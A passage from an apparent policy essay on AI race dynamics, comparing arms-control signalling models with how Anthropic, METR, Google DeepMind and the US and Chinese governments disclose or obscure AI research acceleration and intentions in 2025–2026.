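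Competitors learned little from the assessment beyond its conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a commercial version of the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control, where proof of compliance also exposes secrets. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know how much of the assessment they must take on trust.

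An arms control inspector decides where to look and reports to the other side. METR, by contrast, had access because Anthropic invited it, and a rival that reads the published version cannot check the reasoning. The arrangement can assure a rival that somebody independent has looked, but the repeated-game models require the rival to learn promptly that a company has started to race, and the arrangement cannot yet provide that.

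Anthropic's public account had also been less informative than its private one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the two versions of the company's August risk report. The public version put the speed-up of Anthropic's research below a factor of 2. In the private version, the central estimate was just under 2, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

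AP (2026) simplified the finding further. METR's estimate applied to well-specified tasks and had a wide margin of error, but AP's report began by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. A competitor that reacts to headlines may speed up in response to a finding that METR meant as a cautious warning. Safety warnings have this effect in Ding's model, although nobody has shown that any company reacted this way to METR's estimate.

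Google DeepMind's accounts of its progress are harder to reconcile. In its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the company found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though it was automating some parts of that work with people still involved. At the end of November, Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* reported that the company attributed Gemini's recent gains to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. It also reported that AI agents already controlled part of the computing power used to develop the next models.

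The two statements may both be true. AI could do a growing share of the work without speeding up the whole process if people remain the bottleneck, and much can change in a month at the current pace. A company also has reasons to stress caution in a safety report and success in an interview. A rival trying to infer DeepMind's speed would get a different answer depending on which statement it used.

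Most hidden-capability models assume that each side knows its own strength, and these cases cast doubt on that. Anthropic and METR had access to internal data and still could not say whether progress had sped up by a tenth or had nearly tripled. Companies know much more about their own models than outsiders do, but they are still partly in the situation Armstrong and colleagues described, in which no team knows its own strength or its rivals'. The uncertainty made every team in that model more careful, but this result depended on all teams having the same accurate view of the odds, and nobody has shown that AI companies do.

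### How Washington and Beijing judge each other

In September 2026, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, gave the official case against a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In Baliga and Sjöström's terms, he considered the rival almost certain to build and the loss from being the only one unarmed very high. Almost any government with those beliefs would race. Nobody outside the government can see what evidence Bessent had for his conclusion about China's intentions.

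American officials have also disagreed in public about how far behind China is. In June 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said the gap might be three to six months. A few months later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said American AI dominated and the Chinese company DeepSeek trailed far behind. The two men had different purposes, and a short gap supports a call to hurry while a long one supports a claim of success. Their statements are therefore poor evidence of what the government believed, just as Soviet boasts about missiles were poor evidence of what missiles the Soviet Union had.

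Chinese leaders have said openly that they are behind in some areas. At a Politburo meeting in April 2025, Xi Jinping told officials to recognise the gaps in China's AI and redouble their efforts, and also called for systems to give early warning of AI risks. At Davos that January, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car that can't safely accelerate without working brakes. A country that is behind could say these things whether it is cautious about AI or determined to catch up, since either way it would want the leading country to slow down.

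China and the United States both signed the declaration at Bletchley Park in 2023. China also signed the statement at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but the United States refused. Neither country signed the Paris Call in November 2026. None of these texts limited what a signatory could build, so a government could sign or refuse for diplomatic reasons alone.

The incident channel that the two countries agreed to set up in September 2026 could provide better evidence, because each use would show how a government behaves when something has gone wrong. Amodei welcomed the channel in his November essay but still supported export controls on chips. IFP recommends that US intelligence agencies get better at collecting and analysing information on foreign AI development. Better intelligence about Chinese laboratories would mostly reveal capabilities. After 1961 the United States could count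 Soviet missiles fairly well, but it kept building its own because it still did not know what the Soviet Union intended.
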